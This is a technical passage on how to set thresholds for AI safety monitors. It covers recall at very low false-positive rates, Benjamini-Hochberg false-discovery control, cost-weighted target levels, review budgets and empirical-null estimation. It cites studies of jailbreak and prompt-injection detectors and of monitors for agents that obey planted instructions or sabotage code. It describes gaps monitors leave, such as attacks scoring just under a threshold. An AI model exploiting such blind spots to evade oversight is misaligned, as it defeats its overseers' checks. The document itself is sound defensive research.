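The rewording in that study damaged the whole ranking, so the AUROC fell too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found monitors whose ranking stayed good while their recall collapsed in the tail. The researchers ran four detectors based on internal activity on four language models, with 12 families of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and set the thresholds on real user prompts. The table gives averages over the 12 families for five of the 16 combinations of detector and model.

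| Detector and model | AUROC | Recall at a 5% target | Recall at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| Linear probe on Llama-2 | 0.950 | 71% | 36% |
| Linear probe on Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |
| GradSafe on Llama-2 | 0.937 | 70% | 22% |
| HiddenDetect on Vicuna | 0.930 | 53% | 27% |

The targets in the table are false-positive rates. The combination with the highest AUROC has the lowest recall at the 1% target, and the 42% in the third row is the best of all 16 combinations. For one attack family on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% target. Normally distributed scores with the same AUROC would give a recall above 50%. On Llama-2, MTK's recall for the same family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack's scores lie in a narrow band just below the threshold.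 The hypothetical monitor whose harmful p-values are all 0.00002 has the same kind of jump, but at a much lower false-positive rate.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar gap for a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms the monitor caught none of 38 cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the AUROC treats each attempt separately and the threshold applies to groups of ten attempts. In another test, training a monitor for low false-positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao calls that result exploratory, and training for a 5% false-positive rate made recall worse.

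Two 2025 studies also measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a popular detector of planted instructions. Its developers had reported 71% recall at that rate, but its recall on the PromptShield benchmark was 12.8%. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a safety classifier reason before answering improved its overall accuracy but cut its recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. On other data, the commercial service that *SITO* audited caught 88.6% of harmful English test cases with 1.3% false positives, though language models had written those cases. Training data also matters. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, a classifier trained without ordinary harmless text gave 7% to 11% of everyday prompts scores near 1. Its threshold had to rise to 0.9995, which cut its recall to 40%.

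Companies that build monitors for their own products report the lowest false-positive rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. One probe missed 10% of short attacks and 28% of attacks rewritten as stories. It flagged 0.1% of ordinary short coding prompts, but 5.4% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. If one item in 100 were such a question, these questions alone would cause about 5,400 false alarms in 10 million items.

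*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports even lower rates for Anthropic's classifiers, which are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial, and earlier versions flagged between 0.036% and 0.073%. These figures include any correct flags, so the false-positive rates may be lower. Recall on that traffic is unknown. One of the paper's probes, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats, let harmful answers through about 1.4% of the time on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards.

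### The distance to one in 100,000

None of these studies demonstrates useful recall at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, would mean up to 5,000 false alarms in the running example. Even with perfect recall, a monitor with that false-positive rate could keep false alarms to 10% of its flags only if at least one item in 220 were harmful. For the best detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested to meet the same limit at a 1% false-positive rate, about 18% of the traffic would have to be attacks. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents comes closer, with at most one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 runs, but its recall on real traffic is unknown. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reports perfect performance on tests in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes.

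Some monitors may be better than these figures suggest, because most test sets are too small to show it. By a formula in Gao's paper, a developer needs about 300,000 independent benign examples to set a threshold and be 95% confident that it flags at most one in 100,000 benign outputs. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a detector called JBShield raised one false alarm on 1,805 benign prompts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 380. The largest benign set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for planted instructions, has 7,504 texts. Even a result of no false alarms on that set could only support a claim that the true rate is below about one in 2,500.

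The same problem arises when estimating how much harm a monitor misses. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of mental health conversations with an AI, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations to bound the share in which the system failed to respond to a risk of self-harm. The study used the rule of three, under which finding no failures among n cases gives an upper limit of 3/n, or 0.5% for 600 cases. If one in 10,000 items were harmful, a random sample of 600 would have only a 6% chance of containing any.

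Combining monitors can increase separation. In the bell-curve model, averaging two equally good scores with independent errors multiplies μ by √2. Two monitors with μ = 3 are then equivalent to one with μ = 4.24, and recall under BH rises from 2% to about 43%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, recall rises only to about 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. They also found that averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

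## Choosing the target level from the number of items and the cost of errors

Most of the examples so far have used a target level of 10%, which is only a convention. BH keeps the false discovery rate within whatever level the developer picks, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer 10% to 1% or 50%. One way to choose is to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, then find the level that minimizes the total harm from mistakes.

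Neuvial and Roquain treat α as a tuning parameter that minimises the number of wrong decisions, rather than as a guarantee about the share of false flags. They extend *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures* (Bogdan, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2011), which allows misses and false alarms to have different weights.

### The threshold with the fewest errors

Bogdan and colleagues charge a cost δ₀ for each false alarm and δ_A for each miss, and add up the costs over all items. Someone who knew the base rate and both score distributions could then decide each item separately. The best rule flags an item with score s if

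f₁(s)/f₀(s) ≥ τ × δ₀/δ_A, where τ = (1 − π)/π.

Here f₁ and f₀ are the densities of harmful and benign scores, and τ is the number of benign items per harmful one, which is 9,999 in the running example. Bogdan and colleagues call this rule the Bayes oracle. No developer can use it, but it shows the best performance any rule could achieve.

Neuvial and Roquain mostly assume equal costs. The Bayes threshold is then the score at which f₁/f₀ equals τ, so an item with this score is as likely to be harmful as benign. With μ = 5, the ratio is exp(5s − 12.5), which reaches 9,999 at s = 4.342.

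The next step is to find the BH target that leads to this threshold. Let t be the p-value at the Bayes threshold, here 0.00000706, and let C be the recall there, here 74.5%. Neuvial and Roquain define the optimal recovery parameter as

q = C/(τt),

which is the number of correct flags per false alarm. In the example it is 10.55. One flag in every 1 + q is therefore false, and the best target level is

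α = 1/(1 + q) = 0.087.

The table shows what happens at other levels, still with μ = 5.

| Target level | Harmful items flagged | False alarms | Misses plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 552 | 6 | 454 |
| 0.05 | 697 | 37 | 340 |
| 0.087 | 745 | 71 | 326 |
| 0.10 | 757 | 84 | 327 |
| 0.20 | 815 | 204 | 389 |
| 0.50 | 895 | 895 | 1,000 |

The conventional 10% target does almost as well as the best level, and any target between 5% and 10% keeps errors within about 4% of the minimum. At a target of 50%, each correct flag comes with one false alarm, so the monitor makes as many errors as one that flags nothing. Neuvial and Roquain show that q is never below 1 in their models, so with equal costs the best level is never above 50%.

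### How the level changes with the number of items

The theory describes what happens as the number of items m grows. Neuvial and Roquain let harm become rarer at the same time, with τ = m^β for some β between 0 and 1. They also assume that recall at the Bayes threshold stays away from both 0% and 100%. This requires μ to grow as harm becomes rarer and to stay close to the boundary for finding harmful items in the normal model.

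A rough calculation shows why the best level then falls. A narrow band of scores at the Bayes threshold s contains as many benign items as harmful ones. The tail of a bell curve falls off so quickly that the number of benign items above s is about 1/s times their density at s. If recall stays the same, the number of false alarms per correct flag is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s. Since s grows like √(2 log τ), the best level shrinks like 1/√(log m).

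Neuvial and Roquain prove a more general version for a family of distributions with density proportional to exp(−|x|^ζ/ζ). The number ζ controls how fast the tail falls off, and ζ = 2 gives the bell curve. When harmful scores have the same shape but are shifted upward, and ζ is above 1, they show that BH is asymptotically optimal if

- α_m tends to zero, and
- log(1/α_m) grows more slowly than (log m)^(1 − 1/ζ).

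"Asymptotically optimal" means that the ratio of BH's errors to the smallest possible number tends to 1. The second condition stops the target from shrinking so fast that BH loses recall, as a target of 1/m would. If α_m is proportional to 1/(log m)^(1 − 1/ζ), BH's errors exceed the minimum by a fraction that is at most a constant times that quantity, which is 1/√(log m) in the normal case.

This is very slow convergence. To halve 1/√(log m), a developer starting from 10 million items would need 10^28. The constants can also be generous. In one of Neuvial and Roquain's examples with 1,000 items, their bound allows about 101% more errors than the minimum, while the actual excess is below 10%. (They calculate this for the fixed threshold that BH approximates.)

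Bogdan and colleagues get a different rate because they model harmful scores as more spread out than benign ones, rather than shifted upward. With equal costs, their recommended level is proportional to 1/log m. They point out that the theory does not determine the constant of proportionality, which matters a great deal for any particular m. A monitor that gives harmful items higher scores is closer to Neuvial and Roquain's shifted model.

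Abraham, Castillo and Roquain (2021), in *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences*, reach a similar recommendation without assuming that items are harmful at random. Like Arias-Castro and Chen, they measure total error as the false discovery rate plus the expected share of misses, and they suggest a level of about 1/√(log m). For monitors near the boundary, they prove that once m is large enough, BH with a fixed level α has a total error at least α above the best possible. A looser target barely increases recall at that size, so almost all of the false discovery rate it allows is added to the total error.

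Ten million items is far from that limit. In the running example with μ = 5, the total is 0.343 at a 10% target and 0.342 at the best level. This difference is about a hundredth of the theorem's eventual penalty of 0.1.

α_m is also misleading as advice about traffic volume, because the best level changes with m only under the assumption that harmful items become rarer as volume grows. The Bayes threshold depends on the base rate and the two score distributions, but not on m. If a company's traffic grows from 10 million to 100 million items with the same monitor and base rate, the best level stays at 0.087.

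If harm becomes rarer and the monitor does not improve, the best target level goes up. With μ fixed at 5, it is 0.056 when one item in 1,000 is harmful, 0.087 at one in 10,000 and 0.119 at one in 100,000. Recall at the Bayes threshold drops from 87% to 58% over this range, so there are fewer correct flags for each false one. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that separation improves enough to keep recall up. But a developer has no reason to expect the monitor to improve just because traffic grows.

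### The explicit formula and fixed levels

For a particular number of items, Neuvial and Roquain suggest guessing β and C and calculating the level that would be best if the guesses were right. Call the guesses β₀ and C₀. For normal scores, the formula is

α_m = 1/(1 + q), with q = m^(−β₀) × C₀/t₀,

where t₀ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √(z² + 2β₀ log m), and z is the score that such a variable exceeds with probability C₀. Their default guess is β₀ = C₀ = 1/2. Then z = 0 and the threshold is simply √(log m).

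| Number of items | Assumed base rate | Assumed μ | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 3.03 | 0.194 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 | 3.72 | 0.168 |
| 100 million | about 1 in 10,000 | 4.29 | 0.150 |

Increasing the number of items ten-thousandfold lowers the target level by less than a quarter, even though the formula also assumes a much better monitor. For the 10 million items in the running example, the formula gives 0.158.

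Neuvial and Roquain compared this formula with fixed levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. They varied the true sparsity and recall over their whole ranges, with the number of items, m, between 25 and 1 million, and measured how far each method's errors exceeded the minimum. A fixed score threshold based on the same guesses did poorly when the guess about sparsity was wrong, and got worse as m increased. BH did much better because its threshold depends on the data. With the formula for α_m, BH came within 10% of the minimum in a larger share of settings as m increased.

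Neuvial and Roquain describe the results for fixed levels as "less clear-cut" than the theory, in which a fixed level is always suboptimal in the limit. At 1 million items their formula gives 0.17, which is close to ordinary choices such as 0.1 or 0.2. A fixed level can do well overall, but the settings in which it does best depend on the level and the number of items. They recommend their formula to people who have some idea of the likely sparsity and recall.

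The next table makes a similar comparison for the running example. Each entry in the last four columns is the number of misses plus false alarms.

| μ | Best level | At the best level | At 0.10 | At 0.158 (formula) | At 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 966 | 982 | 974 | 970 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 703 | 725 | 705 | 704 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 326 | 327 | 354 | 389 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 100 | 147 | 213 | 270 |

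The formula is nearly perfect at μ = 4, where the true recall is close to the guess of one half. At μ = 6 it produces more than twice the minimum number of errors, because such a good monitor can work with a much stricter target. The quality of the monitor therefore matters far more here than the number of items. A developer who has measured recall on realistic harmful examples should use that figure in the formula instead of the default.

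### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

So far a miss has counted the same as a false alarm. This is hard to defend if a false alarm takes five minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss means that nobody notices an agent sabotaging code. Neuvial and Roquain discuss a weighted version in which a miss counts λ times as much as a false alarm, with λ between 1 and τ. The threshold is then the score at which f₁/f₀ equals τ/λ, and the best BH level is again the false share at that threshold. The table gives the results for μ = 5. Its first row covers the opposite case, in which a false alarm counts more than a miss.

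| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best level | Harmful items flagged | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 578 | 8 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 745 | 71 | 68 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 868 | 519 | 116 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 943 | 3,119 | 338 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 979 | 15,356 | 1,361 |

If a false alarm takes five minutes to review, λ = 100 makes a missed harm equivalent to a little over eight hours of review. That seems low for any serious incident, yet it raises the best level from 9% to 77%. At this weight, the total loss is equivalent to about 8,800 false alarms with the best level and 24,400 with a 10% target. The 10% target would save 268 hours of review but miss 186 more harmful items.

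By the same calculation, the last item that BH flags at a 10% target has about a 55% chance of being benign, or odds of 1.2 to 1. Flagging it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who chooses 10% for this monitor is therefore acting as if missing a harmful output were as bad as losing about six minutes of a reviewer's time. With a weaker or stronger monitor, the same target would imply a different trade-off.

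A 77% target guarantees little about the quality of the flags, but BH still limits the number of false flags when the traffic contains no harmful items. A bound that Bogdan and colleagues use in their proof limits the average number on such traffic to α/(1 − α)², which is about 0.12 at a 10% target and about 14 at 77%. A fixed threshold at the same place, a score of 3.42, would raise about 3,100 false flags on the same traffic.

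If a flag suspends a customer's account without human review, a false alarm may be worse than missing a minor violation. The suggested target is about 1% when a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss (first row of the table). A developer could reasonably run BH twice on the same scores, with a strict target for automatic suspension and a loose one for review.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) argues against FDR control in product experiments, where companies test many changes and most have no effect. It says that false positives are expensive there, and that FDR control is too permissive when, for example, 70% of the tested effects are null. The point about costs is sound, but the one about the null share is weaker because BH already tightens its limit when real effects are rare. If a false positive is very expensive, a company can lower the FDR target instead of giving up FDR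 control.

Weighted costs can also justify a level that does not change with m. Bogdan and colleagues prove that BH with a constant α is asymptotically optimal if the relative cost of a miss grows without limit but slowly enough. Neuvial and Roquain extend the result to shifted scores. In the normal case, a constant level achieves their best rate when λ is proportional to √(log m). Between 10,000 and 100 million items, √(log m) grows by only 41%, so a developer who thinks a miss is 41% more serious at the larger scale can keep the level about the same. Estimates of a missed harm's cost will usually be far less precise than that, so the choice between fixed and shrinking levels matters little in practice.

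λ is hard to determine. Gao formulates the monitoring problem with explicit benefits and costs, but the experiments limit false alarms instead and do not measure the cost of an unnecessary review or a wrongly blocked action. Without that measurement, a developer can still ask how many hours of review would be justified to catch one more case of a particular harm. The answer will differ between a rude reply and help with a biological weapon, so a monitor that covers both should probably not use a single target for everything it flags.

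### Reviewing a fixed number of items

The cost calculation assumes that every review costs the same, but a small team cannot easily add hours when the number of flags rises. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident with 5,000 flags and a team that can process about 50 agent runs a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, during which misaligned agents could cause more damage and trigger more flags. At the same pace, even the 841 flags that BH raises in the running example at a 10% target would take about 17 weeks.

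According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), review capacity determines a monitor's threshold in practice, rather than a target for precision. It cites an AI control study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which people could review 2% of an agent's runs. At that rate, people could review 200,000 of the 10 million items. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also starts from a review budget, but uses two thresholds. The system accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects cases below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. The developer picks the best-performing pair of thresholds that keeps the expected number of reviews within the budget.

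For a monitor with one score, the simplest rule of this kind is to review the K highest-scoring items. Its big advantage over BH is that it needs no p-values and therefore no benign distribution. Its weakness is that K stays the same however much harm there is. The next table compares reviewing the top 841 items with BH at a 10% target, for 10 million items and μ = 5.

| Harmful items present | Top 841: harmful found | Top 841: false alarms | BH: harmful found | BH: false alarms |
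|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 841 | almost none | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 757 | 84 | 757 | 84 |
| 100 | 89 | 752 | 56 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 841 | 0 | usually none |

When there are only 100 harmful items, a fixed budget of 841 reviews finds 33 more of them than BH but adds 746 false alarms. This is a good use of the reviewers' time if they are already available and have no more useful work to do. When there are 10,000 harmful items, BH flags about 10,000 items, more than the team can review, but the developer can at least tell from the length of the list that something has changed. A team that always reviews 841 items would notice only that nearly all of its flags had become correct.

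Abraham and colleagues analyse the top-K rule in the ideal case where K equals the true number of harmful items. They prove that it makes at most twice as many errors as the best fixed threshold, and that near the boundary it eventually makes about twice as many as the optimum. A benign item takes the place of each harmful item the list misses, so misses and false alarms are always equal in number, whereas the best threshold has far more misses than false alarms. In the running example, the top 1,000 items include about 189 benign ones and leave out about 189 harmful ones, for a total of about 379 errors before rounding, which is 16% more than the minimum of 326.

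A review budget also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the running example, a team that reviews the top 4,062 items acts as if one miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, while a team that reviews only the top 816 acts as if the two were equally bad. If a developer thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms but has enough staff for only 816 reviews, that is a reason to hire more reviewers or automate the first stage of review.

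The developer can combine the two approaches by running BH at a level based on costs. If the resulting list is too long, the team can start with the highest scores, where false alarms are rarest. If BH flags fewer items than the team can handle, reviewers can continue down the ranking, but the target then no longer applies to everything they review.

Both rules need scores that can distinguish the most suspicious items from one another. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that no threshold that flags anything can have a false-positive rate below the share of benign items that get the maximum score. Benign items can easily get the maximum score when a language model rates items from 1 to 10. If one benign item in 1,000 gets a 10, about 10,000 benign items share the top score in the running example. A team with time for 841 reviews would have to pick among the top-scoring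 items at random. BH with a 10% target would flag nothing, because every top-scoring item would have a p-value of 0.001, and BH flags items with that p-value only if there are at least 100,000 of them.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula for α_m assumes moderate recall. The choice of level hardly matters for a very weak monitor, because every level leads to nearly as many errors as flagging nothing. The default guess is far too lenient for a very good monitor, as the results for μ = 6 show.

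It also assumes that all harmful scores come from one distribution of a known shape. *Asymptotic Bayes optimality under sparsity for generally distributed effect sizes* (2010) considers more general alternatives in the framework of Bogdan and colleagues. Abraham and colleagues allow each harmful item to have its own separation, and show that difficulty depends on how many of the items fall below the boundary rather than on the average separation. Suppose half of the harmful items have μ = 3 and half have μ = 7, so the average is still 5. A threshold at the boundary of 4.29 then misses 45% of the harmful items, compared with 24% when all have μ = 5. With equal costs, the best level falls from 0.087 to about 0.023, because a strict threshold can detect the easy half and most of the hard half scores too low to detect.

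This is probably closer to real traffic, where a monitor may detect requests for malware very well but subtle sabotage poorly. A developer could estimate the mixture from labelled examples, but only for kinds of harm that somebody has already found.

The most important assumption is that the developer knows the benign distribution. Bogdan and colleagues note that BH can be applied directly only when this distribution is fully specified. In the earlier example where the benign standard deviation was 1.1 instead of 1, BH with a 10% target made roughly 970 errors, almost as many as flagging nothing. Using the correct standard deviation results in more than 600 fewer errors, while changing the target from 10% to 8.7% in the running example results in one fewer.

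## Estimating the benign distribution from the monitored traffic itself

A monitor's scores have no standard theoretical distribution. But the developer in the running example has 10 million scores, nearly all from harmless items, so it seems natural to estimate the benign distribution from them. Efron proposed this approach in 2004 for genetics, where researchers had a theoretical distribution but often found it was wrong.

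### Efron's empirical null

In a typical gene study, researchers compare two groups of patients and give each gene a score. If the gene has nothing to do with the disease, its score should follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which Efron calls the theoretical null. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* describes two studies whose scores did not follow this curve. The central peak of the histogram was too wide in a breast cancer study of 3,226 genes and too narrow in an HIV study of 7,680 genes, where its standard deviation was about 0.75.

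Efron assumes that most scores near the centre come from null cases. He fits a bell curve, called the empirical null, to the central part of the histogram, estimating its mean and standard deviation, and extends the curve into the tails to calculate p-values. The choice between the two nulls can decide the outcome of a study because it can change how many genes BH finds at a 10% target.

| Study | Theoretical null | Empirical null |
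|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 107 | 0 |
| HIV | 22 | 180 |

Efron gives four reasons why the textbook curve can fail: measurements that are not normally distributed, unrecorded differences between patients, correlation between measurements that should be independent, and correlation between genes. The unrecorded differences probably have the closest counterpart in monitoring, where scores may vary with an item's language, length or topic for reasons unrelated to harm.

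Estimating the null also makes the estimated false discovery rates less precise. In Efron's simulation with 1,500 cases, it made their standard error two to three times as large in the region that matters for flagging. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) treats this loss as unavoidable when the theoretical null is clearly wrong, and a monitor usually has no theoretical null.

### Plug-in BH and its sensitivity to the spread

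The simplest version of the idea needs only two numbers from the traffic. The developer

1. takes the median of all scores as the benign mean,
2. finds each score's distance from that median, takes the median of these distances and divides it by 0.674, which gives the benign standard deviation,
3. calculates p-values from the bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, and
4. runs BH on them.

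The second step divides the median absolute deviation by 0.674 because half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre. Statisticians prefer these estimators to the ordinary mean and standard deviation because a few extreme scores hardly affect them. A single faulty score of 10,000 among the 10 million would raise the standard deviation from 1 to 3.3 but would barely change the median or the median absolute deviation.

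Statisticians call the whole method plug-in BH. It needs a very accurate estimate of the benign standard deviation. The next table shows this for the running example, with μ = 5, a 10% target, and a true benign standard deviation of 1.

| Estimated standard deviation | Threshold score | Harmful items flagged | False alarms | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.70 | 904 | 1,088 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 4.03 | 834 | 281 | 25% |
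| 1.00 | 4.30 | 757 | 84 | 10% |
| 1.05 | 4.56 | 669 | 25 | 4% |
| 1.10 | 4.83 | 569 | 7 | 1% |

If the estimated standard deviation of the benign scores is 5% too low, a quarter of the flags are false. If it is 10% too high, very few flags are false, but recall falls from 76% to 57%. The tail of a bell curve falls off like exp(−s²/2), so a relative error of δ in the standard deviation changes the false-alarm rate at a score s by a factor of about exp(δs²). Near the BH threshold, s² is about 18.5, so each percentage point of error changes the number of false alarms by about a fifth.

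Errors in the mean matter less because they make the exponent δs instead of δs². If the developer sets the mean a tenth of a standard deviation too low, the share of flags that are false rises from 10% to about 16%.

### When plug-in BH can match the oracle

*False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2022) establishes how rare the harmful items must be for this to succeed. Its model assumes that the m scores are independent and that more than half of them come from a single normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The other scores can follow any distributions. Without that majority, it would be impossible to tell which group is benign.

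Their oracle is BH run with the true mean and standard deviation. A procedure mimics the oracle if it meets two conditions as m grows, whatever the harmful scores look like:

- its false discovery rate exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks to zero, and
- the probability that it finds a smaller share of the harmful items than the oracle also goes to zero, after a vanishingly small reduction in the oracle's target.

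The second condition compares the two procedures on each run, so the all-or-nothing rules in Nie and Wu's examples cannot satisfy it by having good average recall.

Roquain and Verzelen prove that plug-in BH with the median and the median absolute deviation mimics the oracle if the number of harmful items is much smaller than m/log m. If the number can be much larger than that, no procedure mimics the oracle. For m = 10 million items, m/log m is about 620,000, or 6% of the traffic. This is not a sharp cutoff, because the theorem describes only orders of magnitude.

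The logarithm arises because the number of false alarms is sensitive to the estimated spread. If h of the m items are harmful, they can distort the estimated standard deviation by a fraction of about h/m, which changes the number of false alarms by a factor of about exp(s² × h/m). At the strictest thresholds that BH uses, s² is about 2 log m, so this factor stays close to 1 only if h is small compared with m/log m.

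If the developer knows the standard deviation and estimates only the mean, s replaces s² and the boundary rises to m/√(log m), about 2.5 million items here. Roquain and Verzelen show that beyond this boundary, for any way of estimating the mean, there is a case in which, with probability close to one half, roughly half or more of the flags are false. The number of false flags is then at least m^(3/4)/2, or about 89,000 for 10 million items.

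They also consider other symmetric benign distributions whose shape and scale the developer knows. For the family in Neuvial and Roquain's theorem, with ζ above 1, the boundary is m/(log m)^(1 − 1/ζ). For the double-exponential distribution, plug-in BH mimics the oracle as long as the harmful share shrinks to zero, however slowly. A small error in the mean of that distribution multiplies its tail probabilities by nearly the same factor at every threshold, whereas for a bell curve the factor grows as the threshold moves further out.

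### Two explanations for the same scores

The impossibility proof constructs two situations that produce identical traffic. In the first, 80% of the scores are benign and follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, while the harmful 20% lie further out on both sides. In the second, the benign 80% follow a wider bell curve with standard deviation about 1.7, and the harmful 20% lie near the centre.

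The overall distribution is identical in both situations. The oracle is told which situation applies, so it flags many outlying scores in the first and usually none in the second, where those scores are ordinary benign variation. A real procedure has only the scores, so it must apply the same rule in both. It therefore either raises false alarms in the second situation or misses harm that the oracle would catch in the first.

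The ambiguity shrinks quickly as harm becomes rarer. The table applies the same construction to smaller harmful shares. The second column gives the widest benign curve that a developer could confuse with one whose standard deviation is 1, and the third gives how many times more benign items would score 4.3 or above under that wider curve.

| Harmful share | Widest standard deviation confusable with 1 | Factor for benign items scoring 4.3 or more |
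|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1.70 | 660 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.115 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.021 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0002 | 1.004 |

Roquain and Verzelen prove that no procedure can control the false discovery rate when harm is common and also match the oracle when harm is rare. If a procedure controls the rate for harmful shares of up to a quarter, then in some much easier cases, with far fewer harmful items than the boundary allows, it has at least a one-in-five chance of finding less than the oracle does at half the target rate. Conversely, plug-in BH with the median estimators matches the oracle when harm is rare but exceeds its target by a fixed amount in some cases above the boundary.

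Unlike ordinary BH, plug-in BH requires the developer to assume in advance that the share of harmful items is well below the boundary. This assumption seems safe for ordinary traffic, but it may not be for a red-teaming exercise or a small product under a coordinated attack, where more than one item in 20 could be harmful.

These limits depend on allowing harmful scores to have any distribution. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) instead assumes that the noise in every score comes from the same normal distribution and that harmful items differ only in their means. The harmful scores then cannot have the sharp edges that the impossibility proof relies on. Under this assumption, the error in estimating the benign mean and standard deviation shrinks to zero as the number of scores grows, even when a constant share of the items, up to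 nearly half, is harmful.

The running example satisfies this assumption, but real monitors may not. Tehabsim and colleagues found an attack whose scores lay in a narrow band. If the noise had been equal, those scores would have been spread at least as widely as the benign scores.

Even under this more favourable assumption, the developer may not be able to tell how accurate the estimate is. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) shows that, unless the developer knows the harmful share, a valid confidence interval for the benign mean must be much longer than the typical error of a good estimate. Ignoring constant factors, the paper's formulas give an interval length of about 0.03 and an estimation error of about 0.0004 for the running example. If the standard deviation is also unknown, the interval cannot be shorter than about 0.13.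 An error of 0.13 in the mean could raise the number of false alarms by about three quarters.

### Rare harm makes the bulk easy to learn

The running example has 1,000 harmful items, about 1/620 of the boundary, but the precise version of Roquain and Verzelen's theorem is still of little use at this size. Its relative error term is an unspecified constant times log(m/α) × m^(−1/6), and that product is about 1.25 even before multiplying by the constant, so a direct calculation is more helpful.

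If benign scores follow a bell curve, the developer loses almost nothing by estimating it from 10 million scores. The estimates of the mean and standard deviation typically miss by about 0.0004 because of random variation, and the 1,000 harmful items push each of them up by about another 0.0001. Together these errors change the expected number of false alarms, 84, by less than 1%.

Harmful items noticeably distort the estimate of the benign distribution when they are more common. In one of Roquain and Verzelen's illustrations, 150 of 1,000 scores are non-null and the true null has a standard deviation of 2. Estimating that standard deviation from the median absolute deviation gives about 2.4, an error large enough for a monitor to lose much of its recall.

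### The tail that the bulk does not reveal

The calculation for the running example assumed that benign scores follow a bell curve. The median and the median absolute deviation describe the middle of the distribution, but only about one benign item in 120,000 scores above the BH threshold. The calculation relies entirely on the bell-curve formula to extrapolate from the middle to that threshold.

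Suppose benign scores follow the bell curve exactly up to 3.5, but the 2,326 benign items above that halve in number every 0.35 points, instead of every 0.18 points or less as on a true bell curve. This slower decline leaves the median and the median absolute deviation unchanged. Plug-in BH with a 10% target then flags about 790 harmful items and 580 benign ones, so 42% of its flags are false.

Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025) report in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* that null distributions in real data often have heavier tails than a bell curve, for instance because of unobserved differences between cases. Replacing the bell curve with a much broader family of distributions does not solve the problem, because the null then becomes impossible to identify, as Cai and Jin (2010) note in *Optimal rates of convergence for estimating the null density*.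 A surplus of high scores could then come from either harmful outputs or a heavy benign tail, and there is no way to tell which from the unlabelled scores alone.

The bell curve can also fail when many scores are tied. If a language model rates items from 1 to 10 and gives more than half of them a 1, the median is 1 and the median absolute deviation is zero. Every item rated 2 or higher then gets a p-value of zero, and plug-in BH flags them all.

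Roquain and Verzelen offer a way to check candidate benign distributions without assuming their shape. The developer first chooses πₘₐₓ, the largest harmful share that seems possible. For each candidate F₀, the developer subtracts (1 − πₘₐₓ)F₀ from the cumulative distribution of the observed scores. If F₀ is right, the remainder must rise from 0 to πₘₐₓ without falling, apart from random variation. The candidates that pass form a confidence region, which contains the true benign distribution with a chosen probability such as 90%.

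The developer can then run BH with every bell curve in the region. In a simulation with 10,000 scores, a tenth of them harmful with μ = 3, BH flagged at least 532 scores with every curve in the region, compared with 721 for the oracle. This was reassuring even though the harmful share was too large for the general theorem to apply. If BH flags nothing with some curve in the region, Roquain and Verzelen recommend flagging nothing. On the HIV data, BH flagged at least 46 genes with every curve in the region.

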